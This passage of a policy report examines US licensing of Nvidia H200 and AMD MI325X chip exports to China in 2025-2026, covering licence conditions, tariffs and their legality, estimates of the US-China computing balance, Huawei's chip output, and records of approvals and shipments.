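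A cloud company must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. It also may not let the excluded parties use such models remotely. Taken literally, the promise about weights would stop Alibaba from publishing a Qwen model that it had trained on licensed H200s, since anyone, including the Chinese army, can download published weights. BIS would quickly know that Alibaba had published a model, but it would struggle to prove which chips Alibaba had used to train it, because the company has many others.

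### Testing in the United States

The remaining certification is that an independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory chooses a sample from each shipment and confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. It must have no financial stake in the sale and must not be under Chinese control. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

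The testing requirement is the easiest condition to enforce, because all the evidence is in the United States, but it may also be the least useful. The test would catch an exporter that tried to pass off a better chip as an H200. Nvidia has little reason to do this, and the test does not show who will use the chip. BIS announced that the laboratories would verify "performance and security", but the regulation names only performance specifications.

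### How much BIS can verify in China

The government has responded only briefly to doubts about enforcement. In the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it finds appropriate. It can also revoke a licence and penalise an exporter for lying. These powers give Nvidia good reason to be careful, but the company depends largely on what its customers tell it. Morgan Lewis warned exporters that, in recent enforcement cases, a buyer's written assurances had not outweighed other signs that they were false.

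Teter's testimony suggests that Nvidia itself did little to check where its chips ended up. According to Evans, Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on the location of the H200s. When the committees asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every controlled chip it had sold, he replied, "Every one? No" (quoted in Bardella, *THE AGENDA*, 2026). Representative John Moolenaar complained that Teter could not give straight answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

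There was little to check. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS may also have made checks that Teter did not know about. But a few shipments are poor evidence that the system could cope with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Chinese buyers also helped draft the terms. Evans reports that a senior Commerce official asked Teter to help work out the conditions for Chinese purchases. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal to the government. Some consultation was sensible, since there would have been no sales unless buyers accepted the conditions, but BIS was supposed to check these same companies.

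The reviews may have been hurried. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Case-by-case review lets officials refuse a doubtful buyer, but that helps little if their superiors want a quick approval.

### From a 15 per cent share to a 25 per cent tariff

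The payments began with the H20. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Huang and Trump agreed on 6 August 2025 that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent. The Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. An official confirmed to the Associated Press that the share applied to revenue from chip sales to China and that AMD had accepted the same terms.

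Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the deal a "beta test" that might later be extended to other industries, according to Fortune's *There’s a small problem with Trump’s export deal with Nvidia and AMD* (2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi thought it showed China and America's allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". His objection is fair even if the deal was legal, because taking 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales did not make them safer if they were dangerous.

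Teter said that Nvidia never paid, and that he had told the administration it would not because he saw no legal basis for the demand (News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026)). A BIS official had already said that the licences did not explicitly make the payment a condition (Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025)), which would explain how Nvidia could keep selling. Little money was at stake by then, since 15 per cent of the $50 million of H20s that Nvidia sold in the autumn quarter would have been $7.5 million.

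The government made the payment much harder to avoid for the H200. On 14 January 2026, the day before the export rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. An H200 for China now takes the following route:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it into the United States and pays customs 25 per cent of its value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample of the shipment.
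4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence.

American importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the White House ruled out such refunds for this tariff. It also exempted chips for most uses inside the United States, including large data centres, research, startups, consumer products and the public sector.

The tariff applies only to chips within two ranges. One covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200. The other covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which fits the MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its bandwidth is only 3,350. Nvidia could therefore seek case-by-case review for an H100 and, if it got a licence, send the chip to China without paying the tariff.

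Customs also charges the tariff on the chip's value at the border, which can differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia declared an H200 at $20,000 and sold it for $25,000, the government would get $5,000, or 20 per cent of the revenue.

### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Former officials objected on these grounds as soon as the 15 per cent deal became public. Trump's account made the deal difficult to defend, because he recalled telling Huang that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something".

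The government can defend the tariff more easily, because Customs collects it under a different law when the chip arrives and BIS charges nothing for the licence. Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, considers this only a difference of form, because an exporter has to pay the tariff to use the licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) accepts that the ban might cover a charge under another law, but found no court decision interpreting the ban.

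### The power to tax imports

Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Trump (2026) says the threat is that the United States depends on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about a tenth of those it needs. A tariff on chips that enter the country for a test and then leave does little to reduce that dependence. The timing is also awkward, because Trump announced the 25 per cent on 8 December, before the commerce secretary sent him the report with these findings on 22 December.

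The Congressional Research Service sets out two replies. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and Nvidia could avoid it by making the H200s bound for China there. The first reply has some support, because the tariff's exemption for American data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. A company that imported H200s for a smaller data centre might have to pay.

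Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on Section 232. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not let Trump impose tariffs, but the Court contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties. Teter's testimony is less helpful to the government. He said the administration's stated reason for the H200 payment was that more money should go to the Treasury, according to Bardella. He also said Trump had asked Huang how different percentages would affect sales.

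### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any American state. The Supreme Court has also used it to strike down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports, because they burdened exporting. The court allows general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, and fees that match the cost of a government service. A charge of 25 per cent of a chip's value is unlikely to count as such a fee, since the government's cost of testing a chip doesn't depend on the chip's value.

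For the H20, the government could argue that the clause did not apply, because the chips went from Taiwan to China and never left an American state. It cannot argue this for the H200, which passes through the United States. That detour helps the government with the ban on licence fees but weakens its case here. It can still argue that it taxes the chips on arrival, before any export, and that the tariff would not apply to chips made in America. heise online's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the security review as an attempt to open a loophole in the constitutional ban.

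The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain. The critics seem to have the stronger case if a court looks at how the scheme works in practice. The tariff applies to few if any imports other than the chips Nvidia plans to sell to China, and Nvidia imports those only because it cannot otherwise expect an export licence.

### Who could take it to court

A court can rule on these questions only if someone with standing, meaning a legally recognised injury, sues. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates, but they have little reason to sue because the government could refuse their licences if it lost. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had raised the same problem about the 15 per cent deal.

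Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers whose orders arrive late and AI developers whose Chinese competitors get better chips. These plaintiffs would have to show that the licences harmed them and that the government granted the licences because of the payments. States that tax Nvidia's profits might have a simpler claim if the payments reduce those profits.

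Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They asked for company records about the payments but did not ask the court to stop the payments. In March, the Congressional Research Service mentioned no other lawsuit over the payments. It thought that if no one challenged them in court, Congress's response might decide in practice whether the President has this power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Teter's interview that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). He expected further hearings in January 2027.

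## Estimates of how H200 sales would change the balance of computing power

The January rule could let up to a million AI chips go to China, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), though far fewer may arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it mattered most whether China got a few hundred thousand H200s or several million.

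Several groups have estimated how H200 sales would affect the American lead in computing power. Their estimates for 2026 range from the US adding 49 times as much computing power as China, with no exports or smuggling, to the two countries adding nearly equal amounts, with unlimited H200 sales.

### How the forecasts count chips

The forecasts multiply the number of chips made in a year by the computing power of each chip. They differ in whose chips they count and how they measure computing power.

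The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) covers all American-designed chips. The think tank estimated Nvidia's output from its revenue and prices, and assumed the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026. It scaled this up to include Google, Amazon, AMD and others, using Nvidia's 63 per cent share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. It assumed American companies would get three quarters of the chips that did not go to China. For Chinese production, it averaged two forecasts for Huawei and added 50 per cent for other Chinese chipmakers.

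This gave the United States a lead of 31 to 1 without exports or smuggling. If smugglers took 4 per cent of American chips, as the think tank thought they had in 2024, the lead fell to less than 12 to 1.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before Trump's announcement, applies much the same method to the H200. It puts the lead at 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and at about 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales. For the lowest figures, it assumes that China stockpiles chips, other American chipmakers sell there as well as Nvidia, and factories cannot raise output to compensate. The cap in the January rule makes purchases on that scale unlikely.

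The figures of 21 and 49 cover the same chips but use different calculation speeds. A B300, the processor in Nvidia's GB300 modules, calculates three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. The H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. Using the higher 4-bit speed for the American chips that offer it multiplies the American total by about 2.4. In December 2025 the think tank knew of no company that trained large models with 4-bit numbers, so 21 was the more realistic figure at the time.

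*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared only Nvidia and Huawei and did not count smuggled chips. It assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei one million, or two million in a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei. Huawei's chips would then provide less than 3 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's, or about 4 per cent in the generous scenario. Three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Both McGuire and the Institute for Progress were arguing against the sales, although McGuire's generous scenario favours the case for them.

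Epoch AI also tracks the total number of chips sold over several years. It calculates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices. This gave 2.5 million Blackwells up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number at three million. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, so the Chinese figures are less certain.

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Smuggling may add a lot to that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total. On that estimate, China had around two million, and a million H200s would increase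 its stock by half.

### How many chips Huawei can make

The estimates of Huawei's output are easier to compare in H100-equivalents. In the table, one Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, equals 0.8 of an H100, and one Ascend 950, its chip for 2026, equals 0.5.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts collected by the Institute for Progress | 150,000–550,000 | 235,000–610,000 |
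| McGuire, median scenario | 320,000 | 650,000 |
| McGuire, generous scenario | 640,000 | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, published in 2026 | Up to 640,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch's estimate for 2026, which assumes 1.5 million finished chips, is well above the range that analysts gave in autumn 2025. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The 910C and 950 each contain two dies, or pieces of silicon, so this would be enough for only about 800,000 chips.

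Defects are one limit on Huawei's output. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's AI chips work, and puts the share for Nvidia's Blackwells at 60 to 80 per cent. The bank Mizuho put the share for Huawei's 910C at around 30 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of its chips would work at 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies (roughly 665 square millimetres each) would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 950's (roughly 400). Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller for this reason, which would help explain why its chip for 2026 has less processing power than its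 chip for 2025.

High-bandwidth memory is now the tighter limit. The Chinese foundry SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips depends on four supplies of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
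- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the American ban or got through smugglers in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs use newly smuggled memory, though Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

Chips with foreign memory provide more than 40 per cent of Huawei's computing power for the year, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

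Even the Chinese part of the supply is in doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume and that Huawei was shipping some without naming its source. Either Epoch's figure of 240,000 is too high or the memory comes from somewhere else. A million H200s would contain 141 million gigabytes of this memory, nearly three times as much as the Institute for Progress expected China to make in 2026.

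### The H200 and Huawei's chips

| Chip | Processing power (H100 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144, or 96 in a smaller version | 4.0 |

The 910C has fairly competitive specifications but performs worse in use. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that it performs 60 per cent as well as the H100, and treats this as evidence about training. According to the headline quoted by Lockwood, however, the finding was about inference (running a finished model). Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present, so it went back to Nvidia.

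Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates the 950PR much higher than Epoch does, between the H100 and the H200. The number format probably explains most of the difference. The 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, about as many as the H100 performs with 8-bit numbers. When both chips use 8-bit numbers, the 950PR is half as fast as the H100.

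Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should be the first to beat the H200. McGuire expected it at the end of 2027, but Peddie reported in September 2026, in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, that Huawei now planned to release the training version three quarters earlier than previously planned. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

Memory costs have made Huawei's chips expensive too. The price of a 950DT card rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI put the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 at $22,000 to $30,000. Even with a 25 per cent tariff, an H200 at those prices would cost about the same as a 950DT or less, and it has twice the processing power.

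### One estimate worked through

The Institute for Progress' estimate of 31 to 1 is easy to recalculate. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), so a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s.

1. American-designed chips made in 2026 equal 6.89 million B300s, or 26.1 million H100s.
2. American companies get three quarters of them, or 19.6 million.
3. Huawei makes the equivalent of 111,000 B300s and other Chinese companies half as much. Together that is about 167,000 B300s, or 0.63 million H100s.
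4. The American lead is 19.6 ÷ 0.63, or 31.

An H200 counts as one H100. A million of them would raise China's total to 1.63 million and reduce the lead to 12.

The assumptions change one at a time across the table. The third column uses Epoch's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and still adds half as much for other Chinese companies. The last column also uses Epoch's estimate of 23 million for Nvidia, scaled up as before to cover all American chipmakers.

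| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Original assumptions | Higher output for Huawei | Higher output for Huawei and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 15 | 21 |
| 300,000 | 21 | 12 | 17 |
| 1 million | 12 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 3 million | 5.4 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

If no H200s are sold to China, doubling Huawei's output halves the American lead in computing power. Huawei's output matters much less if China buys three million H200s, because China would then be buying far more computing power than it makes. Forecasts from 2025 seem to have underestimated both Huawei and Nvidia, and with a million H200s sold, the two errors cancel out.

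The choice of measure can affect the estimates as much as the number of chips does. Epoch compares chips by 8-bit speed, which favours Blackwells less than TPP does. By 8-bit speed, the original estimate starts at about 21 and falls to 8 with a million H200s.

Displacement has a smaller effect. If three million H200s for China meant three million fewer H100-equivalents for everyone else, the lead would be 4.8 instead of 5.4. The loss could be larger, because a wafer of Blackwells provides more computing power than a wafer of H200s. Smuggling has a larger effect. At the 4 per cent rate the Institute for Progress assumed, it would bring China about another million H100-equivalents in 2026, as much as a million licensed H200s.

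### The case that the totals mislead

Supporters of the sales say that the H200 is an old chip. Selling it fits David Sacks' argument for competing with Huawei while keeping the latest chips out of China. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* cites Nvidia figures showing that a server with 72 Blackwells runs some models ten times as fast as H200 servers. Nvidia has also advertised a 30-fold advantage.

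The Institute for Progress broke down the 30-fold figure. A factor of 2 came from running the Blackwells with 4-bit numbers and the H200s with 8-bit numbers. Another factor of 3.5 came from faster links among the Blackwells, and adjusting for price removed a further 2.5. Dividing 30 by all three leaves the Blackwells with a 1.7-fold advantage for the money. The adjustment for links favours the H200, because it assumes that Chinese engineers could connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Without that assumption, the institute's experts expected Blackwells to do 2.5 to 5 times as much work for the money when serving large models at normal speeds.

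For training, the think tank estimated that a Chinese company would pay about 50 per cent more to match a cluster of B300s with H200s. It would need 2.25 times as many servers, which would cost 23 per cent more in total. Energy would cost 52 per cent more and the network more than twice as much. Servers make up 71 per cent of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent, so the weighted increase is about 45 per cent. A company that can pay this can make up for using an older chip, and the Chinese government might subsidise the cost.

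Huawei's supporters make a similar argument about linking weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and performs about 300,000 trillion operations a second, but it uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The higher power use may not matter much in China, which has several times as much generating capacity as the United States. Huawei also planned a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026.

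Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. These systems suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei can spread the parts over many chips, which reduces the work per chip. But in the 8,192-chip system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

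Linking chips helps Huawei use them better but doesn't increase its supply. McGuire calculated that even in the generous scenario, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. If Chinese engineers can build good systems from many Ascends, they can probably do the same with H200s, which weakens the claim that the H200 is too old to matter.

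In the worked example, selling China a million H200s reduces the American lead from 31 times China's computing power to 12 times. The ratio falls this far because China starts with so little. The gap between the two countries shrinks by only 5 per cent, from 19.0 million H100-equivalents to 18.0 million. Which measure matters more depends on what the computing power is for. China's ability to do a fixed task, such as training one model of a given size, depends on how much computing power it has, regardless of how much the United States has. Competition for customers around the world depends more on the ratio.

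The totals also overstate what sales add if H200s replace other chips. A Chinese company might buy fewer Huawei chips or stop renting Nvidia chips abroad. Huawei's total sales look unlikely to fall for now, because Huawei said it could not meet demand in September 2026, so any chips one customer gave up could go to another. Huawei was also raising prices, but that is weaker evidence of a shortage because rising memory costs explain at least part of the increase. Replacing rented chips is more plausible, and would give Chinese companies more control but add less computing power than the sales figures suggest.

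AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position, proposing that the US allow sales of chips that match the best China can make in commercial quantities, and limit the number sold, taking into account the relative American advantage. The H200 would not qualify in 2026 but might once Huawei makes the Ascend 960 in volume.

### Training, serving and military use

The number of chips one company can get matters for training. McGuire considered a scenario in which Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split three million H200s equally. Each would have 750,000, which would provide nearly three times as much computing power as xAI's Colossus, then the largest data centre in operation. If the four split 900,000, each would have 225,000, which would provide somewhat less computing power than Colossus had at the end of 2025.

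The H200 was still a normal chip for training leading AI models when Trump approved its sale. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation, and expected those chips to remain useful for leading models through 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a report in the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* that training still favoured the H100 and H200. Companies also need chips for experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Experiments can run on many smaller clusters, so even a modest number of H200s would help.

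Serving a finished model depends more on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips compare better. The 950DT has more than 80 per cent of the H200's bandwidth. A Chinese company with both kinds of chip could train on H200s and serve customers from Huawei's Ascends, which would avoid much of the trouble with Huawei's software. A million H200s would still add a lot of capacity, with about 14 per cent more processing power and 25 per cent more memory bandwidth than all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese companies could then serve more customers, run more AI agents and let their models reason for longer.

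The national totals matter least for many military uses. According to AI Frontiers, large numbers of older chips could power military systems and intelligence analysis, among other things. Running a finished model to search intercepted messages or satellite images takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, and the Chinese army could probably get enough chips for this from Huawei. The H200 would matter more if the army needed a model that Chinese companies could not train without American chips, or wanted to run AI on a very large scale.

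The January rule bars H200 sales to military users. But if Alibaba gets licensed H200s, it needs fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei can sell those to the Chinese military instead. The sale to Alibaba would then increase the supply of chips for military use, even if the exporter's certifications were true.

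## What was approved for China and what was shipped in 2026

By 11 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies and had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". This information comes from BIS records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November.

Such records are normally confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that BIS provides them at the request of the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee. The committee can then publish them if keeping them secret would be against the national interest. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), this release was the most detailed so far under the Export Control Reform Act.

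### The buyers

Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters applied to sell 3,444,160 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China. BIS approved about a quarter of them, across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The buyers named in the table come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The figure for other buyers is the total minus the named buyers' chips.

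| Buyer | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok's founder) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent (WeChat, games, cloud) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba (online shopping, cloud) | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
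| Other buyers | about 308,000 | – | about 308,000 |
| **All buyers** | **about 580,000** | **about 300,000** | **879,868** |

The number 75,000 appears seven times, so BIS was probably using it as the limit on how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. ByteDance and Tencent each reached it twice, buying the AMD chips through subsidiaries. On 19 December 2025, Nvidia had applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, nearly six times what BIS approved.

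Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took the ratio of one in four as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The ratio is weak evidence of strictness. Buyers who expect BIS to cut their orders have a reason to ask for too much, and BIS may not yet have decided on the applications for some of the other 2.6 million chips. The ratio also can't be compared with BIS's usual approval rate, which counts applications rather than chips. BIS approved 85 per cent of nearly 38,000 applications in the latest year it has reported on, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A licence for 75,000 chips would count as an approval in that rate even if the exporter had asked for 445,000.

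AMD's share is surprisingly large. On the most natural reading, the January rule caps a chip's exports to China at half of its American sales, so AMD would need to have sold 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States to ship all 300,000 to China. That is a lot for a company that sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

### Nearly a million H100s

The approvals can be converted into H100-equivalents as follows:

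1. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so 580,000 H200s count as 580,000.
2. An MI325X has 1.32 times the processing power (20,919 ÷ 15,832), so 300,000 of them count as 396,000.
3. The total is about 976,000.

Epoch AI expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. If all the approved chips arrived in one year, they would more than double what Huawei adds to China's computing power. They would also cut the American lead in new computing power from 31 times China's to about 12 times, based on the Institute for Progress' estimate for 2026.

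Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, got approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025. That equals the computing power of about 88,000 H100s if the Commerce Department was counting single processors, or nearly 180,000 if it was counting two-processor modules. China's approvals covered 25 times as many chips as Humain's, but 11 times as much computing power in the first case and a little over 5 times as much in the second. If computing power is measured by total processing performance (TPP) instead, these last two figures fall to about 7 and 4.

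The Chinese total covers many companies and Humain is only one, so a single Chinese company is a closer comparison. Tencent's 150,000 chips equal about 174,000 H100s, which is twice Humain's allowance on the lower count and about the same on the higher one. The US treats Saudi Arabia as a partner and China as a rival, yet it approved at least as much computing power for Tencent as for Humain, the Saudi national champion. Humain did get better chips, which need less space and electricity for the same work.

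### Companies on the Pentagon's list

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. BIS approved 272,000 chips for these four companies, 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, whose forecasts for the Council on Foreign Relations appear in the previous section, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the licences for national security.

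The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr. Tencent had been on it since January 2025 and calls its inclusion a mistake. The other three buyers were not on the list then, so the late additions are probably among them. McGuire's criticism applies most strongly to Tencent, because BIS knew the Pentagon's view of the company before receiving the application.

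The list mainly bars companies from Pentagon contracts and does not itself prohibit selling them chips. But the Defense Department also reviews licences for AI chips, so it either raised no objection to these sales or was overruled.

BIS's own Entity List is a greater obstacle, because the January rule bars H200 sales to companies on it. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in June 2026 that Commerce had held off on adding more than 100 companies to the list, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials had already flagged these companies as security risks, but because they were not on the list, they could still be named in an H200 application.

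The committee also objected to some of the other companies in Nvidia's applications. Three of them, Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, appear in several applications, and the committee said public reports had raised questions about whether they might divert chips. Mast, the committee's chairman, called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies". The *New York Times* had found empty offices at both and connections to companies under sanctions. Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales involving them, but he did not say that it had. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". If so, the ratings can't have helped officials decide which buyers to check.

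### What the count leaves out

In about five months, BIS approved the export to China of nearly a million H100s' worth of computing power. The approvals are good evidence of what the administration was willing to let China buy, but much weaker evidence of what China received, because 879,868 is only the most that exporters could ship under these licences.

Even that ceiling is out of date, because BIS kept approving sales after 11 May. By mid-July it had cleared three more Chinese companies to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. EconoTimes reports that the records do not show whether exporters later shipped chips under amended licences or through other jurisdictions. A list of approvals also cannot show who uses a chip after delivery.

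### Shipments from May to November

The first chips shipped between mid-May and mid-July. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that exports had been "minimal". He also called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). He was counting mainland China and Hong Kong together.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That month, Nvidia published a forecast for the quarter to 25 October that assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

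Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in one quarter. Colette Kress, the finance chief, gave the figure on an earnings call on 17 November (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). H20 sales had brought in about $50 million in the same quarter a year earlier. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

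Kress did not give the number of chips. At Epoch AI's estimated average price of $22,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 109,000 H200s, or 14 to 19 per cent of those BIS had approved by May. The real number could be lower if Nvidia raised its prices to cover the 25 per cent tariff or sold complete servers. Adding 100,000 H200s to China's side lowers the Institute for Progress' estimate of the American lead from 31 to 27, a much smaller drop than if every approved chip were shipped.

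The tariff would have raised about $600 million if Nvidia declared the chips to customs at their sale price. That amount is small relative to the federal budget, although Trump had presented the decision in December as good for American taxpayers.

Licensed chips were also a small part of Nvidia's Chinese business. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 per cent of its revenue in the quarter, or $11 billion, according to Inquisitr. The licensed Hopper products made up less than a quarter of that $11 billion, which covers all Nvidia products.

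On the November call, Kress said Nvidia had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China. The committee published the records two days later, and the company then repeated the statement. Its forecast for the next quarter again assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia had assumed the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth, so the forecast alone is weak evidence that shipments have stopped, and the company's direct statement is much stronger.

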